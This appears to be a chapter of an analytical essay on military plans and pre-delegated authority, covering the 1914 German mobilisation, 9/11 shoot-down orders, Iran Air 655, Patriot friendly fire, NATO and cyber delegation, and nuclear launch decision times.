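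The Kaiser could still delay the advance. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he insisted that no troops enter Luxembourg until he had heard from his cousin King George V. When the king's telegram made clear that there had been a misunderstanding, the Kaiser told Moltke he could do as he wanted. He passes the counterfactual test on when the army would cross the frontier, at least for that evening, but if Moltke was right about the railways, the Kaiser fails it on which country the army would attack.

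General von Staab, the head of the railway division, disagreed. According to Tsouras, writing for HistoryNet, Staab learned of the conversation only after the war and took it as an insult to his department. In 1925 he published a book claiming that he could have moved a million men, in four armies, to the east in ten days. Staab had his department's reputation to defend, and his claim, made eleven years later, was never tested against enemy interference. A railway timetable also would not have provided the troops with supply depots, maps or orders for a campaign in Poland. But Staab knew the railways better than Moltke did, and the General Staff had kept up an eastern plan until 1913.

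If Staab was right, the army could have changed direction in days, and the remaining question is how dangerous those days would have been. HistoryNet suggests that a different answer from Moltke might have confined the war to Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, provided France stayed out. It argues that the Franco-Russian alliance obliged France only to consult Russia. Herwig reads the alliance as a clear agreement that both countries would mobilise if Germany or one of its allies did. Trachtenberg quotes a diary note of 6 August in which President Poincaré feared that Germany might accept American mediation, because he expected to win the war. Staab's scheme would have left three of Germany's seven western armies to face a French army that would probably have attacked.

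Moltke may therefore have been right to refuse, even if he exaggerated the difficulty. The Kaiser could not tell, because he had no second estimate of how long the change would take and no time to get one. The officer who could have given him one did not hear of the question until after the war. So Moltke had most of the effective authority over the direction of the attack that evening, whether or not the change was possible.

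### Did the timetables decide?

Historians have argued about the causes of the war for more than a century, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived. A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known claim about plans, that railway timetables imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Tuchman similarly wrote that heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

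Van Evera argues for a mechanism behind this claim. European leaders overestimated the advantage of attacking, so they believed that mobilising one to three days before an opponent could affect the outcome of the war. Many also believed that a country could hide its preparations for a short time. If both beliefs are true, a government that waits for proof of its neighbour's intentions may find out too late. Each government therefore has a reason to mobilise early, even if none of them wants war. Once Germany mobilised, its plan led straight to an attack on Belgium.

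Van Evera's evidence is mostly what leaders said at the time, and he admits that it cannot prove their motives. Not all of them thought they had to mobilise first. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian minister of war, seemed to think that Germany could mobilise two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary, because it would still finish first. Van Evera believes that defenders had the advantage, so a day's delay mattered far less than people thought. Military opinion was therefore part of the reason leaders had so little time to decide.

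The political scientist Jack Snyder traced armies' preference for attack largely to the general staffs, whose prestige and independence benefited from plans for a quick, decisive offensive. Levy (1986), in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, considered the role of routines. A large army can move only by following procedures worked out beforehand, and it may carry them out much as written even after the political purpose has changed. Western Oregon University's *The Outbreak of World War I* adds that civilian officials often did not realise how far existing war plans would limit them in a crisis.

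Herwig calls the timetable argument "specious". He writes that in every capital a group of about a dozen people or fewer chose war, and that the generals' demands had no effect until the politicians had decided. Conrad had called for war for years, and his government had turned him down each time. This is good evidence that soldiers did not start the war on their own, but weaker evidence about the options the politicians had once they were willing to fight. A chancellor can freely choose war with Russia and still find that the only available plan begins with an attack on France.

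Trachtenberg makes a more detailed case that political leaders knew what they were doing. The Russians understood that Germany could not wait while they prepared, because the German plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready. He suspects that the story of armies overwhelming statesmen has lasted partly because it clears every government of blame. Yet he accepts much of the argument about general mobilisation, and thinks that mobilisation cut short a political process that would normally have led to agreement.

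His reservation is that the political process depended on military preparations. Governments took an interest in compromise only because these preparations had made war look likely, and the same preparations also gave them a reason to strike first. In his view, Russia took military steps too quickly and Britain was too slow in its diplomacy. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was prepared to support any reasonable German proposal and to warn France and Russia that Britain would stand aside if they refused it. By then Berlin probably knew of Russia's general mobilisation.

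Two replies in the same forum dispute that the order of mobilisations matters so much. In Jervis's summary, Dale Copeland holds that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement, and that France and Russia mobilised because they saw the war coming. Stephen Schuker agrees that only Germany's leaders were looking for an excuse to strike first. If they are right, the plan took very little away from Germany's leaders, because it gave them the war they wanted. Bethmann's demand in the early hours of 30 July is hard to reconcile with such a settled preference, although a government may waver over something it has long intended. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* finds that the best recent scholarship points to several causes together, including nationalism, fear of future weakness and the culture of the General Staff.

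The evidence fits a divided answer better than Taylor's. Ministers and monarchs decided whether to risk war, and they knew much of the danger when they did. The planners had more control over what kind of war it would be and how soon it would spread. Within a week of Austria-Hungary's declaration of war, a quarrel over Serbia had led to an invasion of Belgium, a route no government had chosen during the crisis.

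### What happened without a plan

Leaders who have to improvise may do worse than those tied to a plan. Austria-Hungary expected to fight Serbia first and Russia later. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, about 20 divisions were to go south against Serbia, leaving fewer than 30 for the great offensive against Russia that Conrad had promised Moltke. If Russia joined the war after the attack on Serbia had begun, troops would have to return mid-campaign over poor railway links. Nobody had decided before the war how to deal with this.

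Hamilton describes how, within weeks, the Russians entered Galicia, in the north-east of the empire, sooner than expected, and the German chief of staff made "frantic appeals" for help. Austria-Hungary broke off the Serbian campaign, leaving Serbia undefeated, and moved its armies north, where it lost a third of its forces in an offensive. Hamilton calls that offensive hopelessly mismanaged, so the change of direction doesn't explain all the losses. Unlike the Kaiser, Austria-Hungary's commanders were able to change course, but doing so contributed to losses they could hardly sustain.

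Italy had considered several plans, and at one point two groups of its leaders were preparing to carry out different ones. It imported 90 per cent of its coal from Britain, and nobody had worked out how to replace that supply. Germany had prepared the first stage of its war in minute detail, but Hamilton notes that it had no plan for what to do if that stage failed. When the French stopped the advance at the Marne in September, the German army had to retreat and dig in.

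More plans would have helped in each case, but every alternative needs staff time and regular revision. The Marine Corps warns against writing so many that the force can't prepare properly for any of them. It suggests including decision points in a plan, where someone has to choose how to proceed, and coupling only the actions that need to be coupled. Germany could have given its leaders such a point by designing a mobilisation that ended at the frontier, as other countries did, but it would have had to give up its surprise attack on Liège.

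Preparing a plan can also be useful when nobody carries it out. The Marine Corps treats planning as a way to learn and adapt, and warns against using it to write a script. People who plan together learn which movements depend on which, so they can depart from the plan without wrecking it. Only those who take part learn this. If the Kaiser had once planned an eastern deployment with Moltke and Staab, he would have known before 1 August roughly how many days it took.

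## Authority to act delegated in advance

Even when a plan is ready to carry out, someone still has to start it. At the bridge with its charges already laid, the report must reach the brigade commander and the code word must travel back. The commander could also save that time by telling the engineer officer on the spot, in advance, to destroy the bridge as soon as enemy tanks reach the far ramp. That would be **pre-delegated authority**, the same kind of advance permission that a confidence threshold gives to the machines White describes.

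A plan specifies what a force will do, and a delegation specifies who may start the action and when. Either can exist without the other. Germany had a detailed plan in 1914, but only the Kaiser could start it. A sentry who may fire at anyone climbing the fence has a delegation but almost no plan. At the bridge, the prepared plan left the commander to choose only whether and when to act, and the delegation hands over that choice as well.

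### The parts of a delegation

A complete delegation has six parts:

| Part | What it settles | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may act | The engineer officer, or the senior sergeant if the officer is hit |
| Trigger | What must happen first | Enemy tanks on the far ramp |
| Limits | What the holder may not do | No demolition while friendly troops or civilians are crossing |
| Duration | When the permission lapses | Dawn tomorrow |
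| Recall | How the superior takes it back | A second code word by radio |
| Duty to report | Whom the holder tells, and when | The brigade, immediately after firing |

Recall is often the weakest part of the arrangement, because it depends on the same communications that were too slow to begin with. Suppose the brigade commander decides at noon to counter-attack across the bridge and sends a recall message that takes ten minutes to arrive. If tanks appear at five past twelve, the officer destroys the bridge with full authority and ruins the counter-attack. A time limit is cruder but needs no message. A mine on the approach road usually has no time limit and can't be recalled, so the decision to lay it may still take effect after the war has ended.

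A report cannot undo the action. It can stop the next one, if the superior learns from it that the trigger was badly chosen.

### Rules of engagement and weapons control

The most common military delegations are **rules of engagement**, standing directives on when and how force may be used. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for military lawyers, describes the edition that took effect in June 2005 as current. Commanders at every level may add rules for their own mission if these comply with their superiors' rules and with the law. A warning order or the order to begin may add further limits.

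An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives unit commanders, wherever they are, the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". Because defense is an obligation, a commander can be at fault for holding fire as well as for firing. Once a competent authority has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may also attack its members without first seeing them do anything threatening.

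Air defenders use a simpler scale, with three settings that a superior can change from hour to hour:

| Setting | What the crew may shoot at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only what they have identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order |

"Free" and "tight" differ only in how crews treat aircraft they cannot identify. Suppose 80 friendly and 20 hostile aircraft pass a battery, and its crew correctly identifies nine out of ten of each. That leaves eight friendly and two hostile aircraft unidentified. Under "tight" the crew lets the two hostile aircraft through, while under "free" it fires at all ten, eight of which are friendly. "Free" makes more sense when no friendly aircraft are flying.

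### 11 September 2001

The American government had a procedure for hijacked aircraft in 2001, but it delegated almost no authority in advance. *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, sets out the steps. An air traffic controller would tell a supervisor, and the report would go up through management to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A hijack coordinator there would ask the Pentagon for an escort aircraft. The Pentagon's command centre would seek approval from the Secretary of Defense's office, and the order would then go down the chain of NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace. The escort, a fighter, would follow five miles behind the airliner and watch.

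The procedure assumed that the hijacked aircraft would be easy to find, that there would be enough time to go through both chains of command, and that the hijackers would not mean to crash. All three assumptions were wrong that morning.

Lower-level officials began to ignore it within minutes. Controllers in Boston telephoned the north-east air-defence sector directly at 8:38. The sector's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, asked his superior, General Larry Arnold, if he could launch fighters. Arnold told him to go ahead and said "we'd get permission later". The order to take off came at 8:46, the same minute the first airliner hit the World Trade Center. The call from Boston gave the military more warning than it received of any of the other three hijackings.

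Permission to shoot took longer. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide in the shelter under the White House told Vice President Dick Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney gave it at once. He said later that President Bush had approved the idea in an earlier call. The commission's staff found no documentary evidence of that call, but the records were incomplete. The north-eastern sector received the authorisation in a chat log message at 10:31, at least 16 minutes after Cheney gave it.

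The aircraft was United 93, which had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The staff estimate that it would otherwise have reached Washington no earlier than 10:13 and probably before 10:23, so the authorisation would most likely have come 8 to 18 minutes too late.

Even then, the sector's commander did not pass the order on to the pilots because he was unsure of its ramifications, and two of his officers did not know how the pilots should act on it. The fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, which were circling Washington, had orders only to identify aircraft ("ID type and tail"). In American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*, military officials say instead that the order was held back because the pilots had no specific targets yet and nobody could tell them simply to shoot down any airliner. At 10:39, Cheney told Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld that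 the pilots had the order.

A second group of fighters had far more freedom to shoot. The Secret Service had asked the District of Columbia's Air National Guard for help, and an agent relayed by telephone what a colleague said the Vice President wanted. The Guard's commander, General Wherley, translated this into "weapons free", which the commission's staff explain as leaving the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Pilots who took off from Andrews Air Force Base at 10:42 or later flew under that rule. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew these aircraft had been launched.

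Different people made the decision for different fighters. The officers who held back the message from the Langley pilots in effect decided that nobody would shoot. A different decision by the president would have changed nothing for those pilots unless he had made it much earlier. Wherley chose the rule for the Andrews fighters, and a lead pilot would have chosen the target.

A standing permission to shoot might not have saved Washington either. The Langley pilots did not know that the threat came from airliners, and their leader, seeing the Pentagon on fire, thought of Russian cruise missiles. The sector first heard that United 93 had been hijacked at 10:07, four minutes after it crashed, and did not know where the aircraft was. Delegating authority in advance saves the time that approval takes, but the people who hold that authority must still be able to recognise when it applies.

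### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing some 290 people. Its captain was following rules revised after an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the revision in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He wrote that the new rules stressed that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their units.

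The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew briefly picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and reported an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was climbing normally inside its corridor, but it was 27 minutes behind schedule and did not answer the ship's warnings.

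When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, the captain, Will Rogers, told the task force commander that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but required him to warn the aircraft first. At 20 miles Rogers held fire, against his air-warfare officer's recommendation, because the crew had detected no military radar signals from the aircraft. As it came closer, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and gaining speed. The aircraft was still climbing, which the air-warfare officer could have seen on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking. Rogers turned the firing key when the aircraft was about ten miles away.

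Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision. Rogers, the captain, knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that he had less than one minute to decide. Rogers was also directing the fight against the gunboats. He used what Crist called "command by negation", in which subordinates proceed unless the commander stops them, and he relied on their spoken reports instead of reading the console himself.

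By the counterfactual test, Rogers made the decision to fire. When he refused two minutes earlier, the ship held fire. But other people supplied nearly everything he believed about the target, and he had no time to check it. He resembles the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model whose chance of being informed has fallen close to zero.

Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, and doubted that the F-14 label mattered much either. Without the label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have been obliged to treat it the same way. Crowe also thought Rogers had every right to suspect a link with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came". If Crowe is right, much of the effective authority lay with whoever had set that starting assumption. According to the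 Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a second American ship nearby, USS *Sides*, had judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, so a different judgment was possible.

Crowe was assessing officers who had followed rules that his own superiors issued. The published investigation omits most of the text of those rules, so outsiders can't judge how much freedom the rules left Rogers. Crist sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the Secretary of Defense agreed, so no officer was formally at fault for the shoot-down.

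### Patriot batteries and automatic guns

A person turned the firing key on the *Vincennes*, but some air defences can select a target and fire without human action. A close-in gun such as the American Phalanx, the last defence of many warships, can search, track and shoot by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Aegis, the radar and weapon-control system on the *Vincennes*, can also engage targets automatically if they meet criteria the crew has entered. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last kilometre and a half to the ship in five seconds, which is too little time to report it and order a response, so the crew has to decide earlier, when it chooses the mode and the criteria.

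The Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, shows what can go wrong with such criteria. The Defense Science Board (2005), in a review for the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that none of the nine did any damage. Patriots also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, identifies the aircraft as a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18 and treats the incidents as a lesson about automated weapons.

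The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. On paper, their delegated authority excluded aircraft. But the system had classified one jet as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so both fell within that authority. A limit on target type protects aircraft only if the system classifies them correctly.

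The Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that operators had learned to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very small error rate can make friendly fire a large share of engagements. The two aircraft hit were about one flight in 20,000, yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven. If the software had misjudged one flight in 1,000 and the crews had believed it, they would have fired at 41 friendly aircraft.

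Other safeguards were weak too. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries often had little contact with other units that could have corrected them. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

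An operator was formally responsible for each battery. But the Army had trained operators to accept the software's classification, and they had only seconds to object, so they could hardly have been expected to reach a different answer. The people who wrote the software and its protocol, and those who designed the training, had most of the effective authority. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which meant changing the displays and the training as well as the software.

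### Preparing forces before NATO agrees

An alliance can take days to approve action. NATO's member states must agree in the North Atlantic Council before the alliance fights. In 2015 they shortened the wait by delegating preparation to NATO's supreme commander in Europe. Stoltenberg, then secretary general, wrote in *NATO Speeds Up Military Decision-Making and Approves New Advance Planning* (2015) that the commander could now "alert, stage and prepare" troops so that they would be ready once the political decision came.

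Suppose the Council needs four days to agree and the troops need ten to get ready. If the troops wait for the Council, they can move on day 14. If the commander starts preparing at once, they can move on day 10, and the Council can take up to ten days to agree without delaying them.

NATO has since developed further arrangements around this delegation. Stars and Stripes (2024), a newspaper for the American military, reported that members would soon approve a new alert system to streamline approval for moving forces in urgent situations. The commander's headquarters said the system would provide a force representing the members' "combined collective will" before a crisis. By January 2026, according to CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, NATO had adopted a new military strategy and a new force model that specifies which forces members should provide and how ready they must be. NATO's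 website still describes the supreme commander as responsible to its Military Committee, under the overall political authority of the Council. Public accounts do not make clear how far he may now go in preparing forces without a further vote.

The delegation covers only preparation, which the Council can in principle reverse, but July 1914 is a reason not to call preparation harmless. Ministers who meet on day 4 may also have to decide whether to publicly withdraw troops from a frontier. The limits on the delegation matter most here, because recalling soldiers from leave binds the Council much less than moving a brigade to the border.

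### Cyber operations

American military hackers used to need the White House's approval for individual operations. In August 2018 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which let the Department of Defense start operations without asking the White House first (PubKGroup, *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*). The Biden administration opened a review of the memorandum. In May 2022 Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, urged President Biden not to change it, arguing that it gave the department speed and agility for operations that could not wait (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher*, 2022).

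The memorandum is secret, and public accounts do not make clear how much the review changed it. Lawyers were still using it as a point of reference in August 2026. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* compares the earlier memorandum's process for approving military operations with the process in a new memorandum, which Trump signed on 12 August 2026. The new memorandum lets vetted private companies attack foreign criminal networks on the government's behalf.

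The new scheme lets private companies carry out cyber operations but leaves the decision to start each one with the government. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve every operation in writing before it begins, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*. No triggering event allows a company to begin without that approval. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*. Crowell & Moring's *License To Hack?* explains that if an operation hits an American target by mistake or exceeds its approved limits, the company must stop at once and notify the Justice Department. It may also forfeit a bond of at least a million dollars.

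An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, argues that approving each step has become too slow, at least in defending networks. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If a program can find a flaw and write the repair, waiting for a person to approve it may let the attacker in first.

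The figures strongly support delegating authority to repair one's own systems, where a bad repair mostly harms the owner, who can often reverse it. They give much less support for delegating authority to attack other people's systems. Crowell & Moring warn that AI tools that act by themselves make an operation more likely to exceed its approved limits "at machine speed", meaning faster than a person can examine each action. By the time the company stops the operation and notifies anyone, the program may have broken into many more systems.

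### How much to delegate

A commander who delegates too little acts late, and one who delegates too much acts wrongly. To compare the two, let *F* again be the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* the harm from failing to act on a real threat. Suppose that a share *p* of the cases that meet the trigger are real, that a superior's approval would arrive in time with probability *s*, and that the superior would catch a share *c* of the false alarms. If the superior never refuses a real case, delegation is better when

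**p × (1 − s) × M > (1 − p) × c × F**

A superior should delegate authority when the expected harm from late approval exceeds the expected harm from false alarms that the superior would have stopped. Suppose approval arrives in time in half of cases and the superior catches four in five false alarms. If nine in ten triggers are real, the superior should delegate unless a false alarm is more than about five and a half times as harmful as a missed threat. If only one in ten is real, the superior should delegate only if a missed threat is more than 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

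The value of *c* is easy to overestimate, because a senior person may know no more than the subordinate. At about 10:30 on 11 September, people in the White House shelter received a report of another hijacked aircraft, five to ten miles away. Cheney again authorised fighters to destroy it, but it turned out to be a medical helicopter. He had only the report in front of him, so asking him added delay without making a mistake less likely. A pilot told to look before shooting would have had a better chance of recognising the helicopter.

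Someone has to judge whether it is right to kill a planeload of passengers to save people on the ground, and to answer for that judgement publicly. A superior may be useful for this even without making the decision more accurate. But a government can make the judgement beforehand and write it into the delegation, leaving the pilot to establish the facts. President Eisenhower went much further when he gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

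The level of delegation tends to depend on the last disaster, and each change corrects the most recent kind of error while making the opposite kind more likely. After the *Stark* failed to defend itself, revised rules encouraged captains to fire sooner. Less than 14 months after that attack, the *Vincennes* fired at an airliner. After the Patriot incidents, reviewers wanted to give operators more control, although a slower protocol would be a handicap against a large missile attack.

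### Triggers and the cases nobody foresaw

A trigger has to be something the holder can observe. Planners usually care about something that can't be observed, such as an intention to attack, so they choose signs that accompany it in the cases they have in mind. The hijacking procedure in place in 2001 was designed for hijackers who wanted to land and negotiate. It relied on the pilot to report the hijacking by radio or by a special code on the aircraft's transponder, which broadcasts its identity to controllers. The hijackers gave no signal, and they switched off the transponder on three of the four aircraft. In 1988, commanders were thinking of fighters, and an aircraft that flew towards a ship and ignored warnings looked like one. An airliner whose crew was not listening to the distress frequency behaved the same way.

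Adding conditions for firing reduces the risk of shooting down a harmless aircraft but increases the risk of failing to stop an attacker. If the *Vincennes* had been required to detect radar emissions from the aircraft as well as receive no reply to its warnings before firing, the airliner would have survived, but so would an attacker that kept its radar off.

Opponents make this worse because they can learn which signs matter. Crowe dismissed several facts in the airliner's favour on those grounds. He argued that an attacker might well fly inside a civil air corridor to cause confusion, and that Iranian fighters had approached American ships in April 1988 without sending any identification signal. He was right about attackers, but if a crew discounts every innocent sign as possible deception, an innocent aircraft has almost no way to show what it is. Turning back might have shown that the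 airliner was harmless, but its crew would have had to know that someone wanted them to turn back.

A person with delegated authority can sometimes notice that a case is strange and refuse to act, especially if the delegation includes the commander's intent as well as the conditions for acting. The officers who withheld the shoot-down order in 2001 did roughly this. So did Rogers at 20 miles, when the missing radar signals didn't fit a fighter. An automatic gun can do this only if its designers foresaw such a case and gave it a rule. The Patriot's software had to assign the two jets to one of its existing categories, and its operators had learned to accept its classification.

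## Nuclear launch: choosing among prepared options in minutes

If Russia fired its land-based missiles at the United States, the American president would have minutes to choose among war plans that others had prepared, and would rely on officers who watch a warning system. Only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. **Launch under attack** is the option of firing American missiles after enemy missiles have taken off but before they land. The deadline comes mainly from America's intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. Submarines can hide and bombers can fly to safety, but silos can't move, and Russia knows where they are.

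### Where thirty minutes go

Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) lays out the sequence minute by minute. According to Jacobson (2018) in *Q&A*, Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman ICBMs in the early 1970s and later wrote a highly classified study of nuclear command for Congress. The times below are Blair's, and the right-hand column gives an assessment of how firm each one is.

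| Minutes after launch | Step | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles' heat | Firm for large missiles; stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably escape notice |
| 4 | Warning officers report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | A procedural deadline, which an unclear picture could upset |
| 4–9 | Staff alert the president and connect advisers | Depends on where everyone is |
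| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president | Depends on how many questions the president asks |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight | Depends on the missiles' paths |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | The most disputed figure |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and proves their identity, and the Pentagon sends the order | Often rehearsed, never done under real attack |
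| 20–27 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and fire them | Often rehearsed, never done under real attack |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | Other accounts also give about 30 minutes |

In Blair's account, the president has 27 minutes. Warning and briefing take ten of them, and sending and carrying out the order takes another ten, which leaves seven to decide.

The procedures are secret, and estimates differ. The Japan Times (2017) reported an earlier figure from Blair of at most 10 minutes. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, quotes an estimate of at most 12 minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, estimates two or three minutes at best.

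The estimates may differ partly because the writers have different views of when the president can start deciding. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) explain in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* that the warning system treats an attack as real only if two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, detect it. On Blair's timeline, the radars may not report until minute 15. A president who waits for them has two minutes left, close to Lewis's figure.

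All these estimates assume missiles from Russia, but missiles from a submarine near the American coast would arrive much sooner. William Odom, a military assistant in the White House under President Carter, once received a false report of such a launch off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that the report made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

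The briefing gives one officer much influence. According to Blair, the head of Strategic Command usually describes the threat, always presents the nuclear options and their consequences, and recommends one. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other advisers may be on the line, but they only listen unless the president asks for their views, and in exercises some have failed to join in time. General John Hyten, who once headed Strategic Command, said that his job was to give advice and that the president had the authority to order a launch (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

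### The first war plan and the search for smaller ones

In the late 1950s, several American commands planned their own nuclear attacks and often chose the same targets. In 1960 the Pentagon merged these plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62, which was to take effect in April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the plan's scale using declassified documents. If the United States struck first with all its forces, it would send more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. If it retaliated with only the forces on high alert, it would send 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. The targets included at least 130 cities.

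The planners also wanted to be very sure of destroying each target. Their criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons against a city like Nagasaki, with a combined explosive power about eleven times that of the bomb that had destroyed Nagasaki. Fred Kaplan, who saw naval files on the plan before the Navy reclassified them, found an estimate of 285 million deaths if the United States used all the forces in the plan. The true figure would probably have been higher, because the planners counted mainly blast damage and largely ignored fire.

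President Eisenhower said his first report on SIOP-62 frightened "the devil out of me". He had been a general and had asked for a less destructive approach, but still could not get one. The head of the Marine Corps objected that the plan did not distinguish between communist countries at war with the United States and those at peace with it. A president who went to war over Berlin would therefore have attacked China as well. The historian David Rosenberg called the plan "an American Schlieffen Plan", and it left a president much like the Kaiser on 1 August 1914, able to withhold the attack but not redirect it.

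President Kennedy asked for more choices. The Joint Chiefs agreed to let a president spare some targets or strike only military ones, but were reluctant to change the plan's basic character. One insider later described the options in the next version as "five choices for massive retaliation", and having more options doesn't help a president much if each would kill tens of millions of people.

President Nixon was briefed on the SIOP on 27 January 1969, a week after he took office (Burr 2005, *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*). His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, feared that the government would be "paralyzed in a crisis" without smaller plans, History News Network reports. Kissinger repeatedly asked the Defense Department for such plans (Burr 2005, *The Nixon Administration, the 'Horror Strategy'*). Nixon did not order them until January 1974, in National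 Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which called for a wide range of limited options. The policy kept the major attacks in case escalation got out of control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Too Mild a Nuclear Option"?*

Some officials resisted smaller options because they doubted that anyone could use a few nuclear weapons without starting a general nuclear war. If they were right, the enemy's reply would soon have taken away the choice that smaller options gave the president. But until planners prepared such options, Nixon could only order the large attacks or hold them back.

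According to a White House memorandum from the Carter years, which the Office of the Historian published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980*, the military had not effectively carried out several of the 1974 order's instructions. The memorandum argues that the plans would reflect the leaders' preferences only if the leaders dealt with the planners repeatedly.

### Authority to fire without the president

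The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the basic problem of nuclear command the **always/never dilemma**. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Advance permission to fire makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. Locks and codes reduce that danger but can block a legitimate order.

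Eisenhower leaned towards "always". According to Burr (2001), he approved instructions in the mid-1950s for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack, and later extended them to other kinds of attack. A February 1957 draft, reproduced in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (President and the Bomb), limits commanders to necessary military targets and to weapons of the necessary size and number, and requires them to report to the president at once.

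In late 1959 President Eisenhower approved instructions for his top commanders. The memorandum to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, survives with many passages blacked out (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). One provision applies if a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president approved, and nobody can reach the Joint Chiefs. Under that wording, a radar warning would not have been enough. Bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled after launch, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander in the Atlantic to tell his bomber crews that they might receive a recall order before reaching their targets.

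Requiring that contact be lost was a weak safeguard because contact could fail for ordinary reasons. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon at the time, later wrote that the link between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of every day. He also wrote that the Pacific commander had passed similar authority to subordinates who regularly lost contact too. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that the declassified papers suggest Kennedy and Johnson kept Eisenhower's instructions in force. Its sources said some elements of the instructions still existed under President Clinton.

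The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for much the same purpose. *Армагедон на автопилот* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the Bulgarian translation of an article for War on the Rocks, describes it as monitoring Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If the system can't reach the top leaders, it can automatically pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, who then decides whether to launch.

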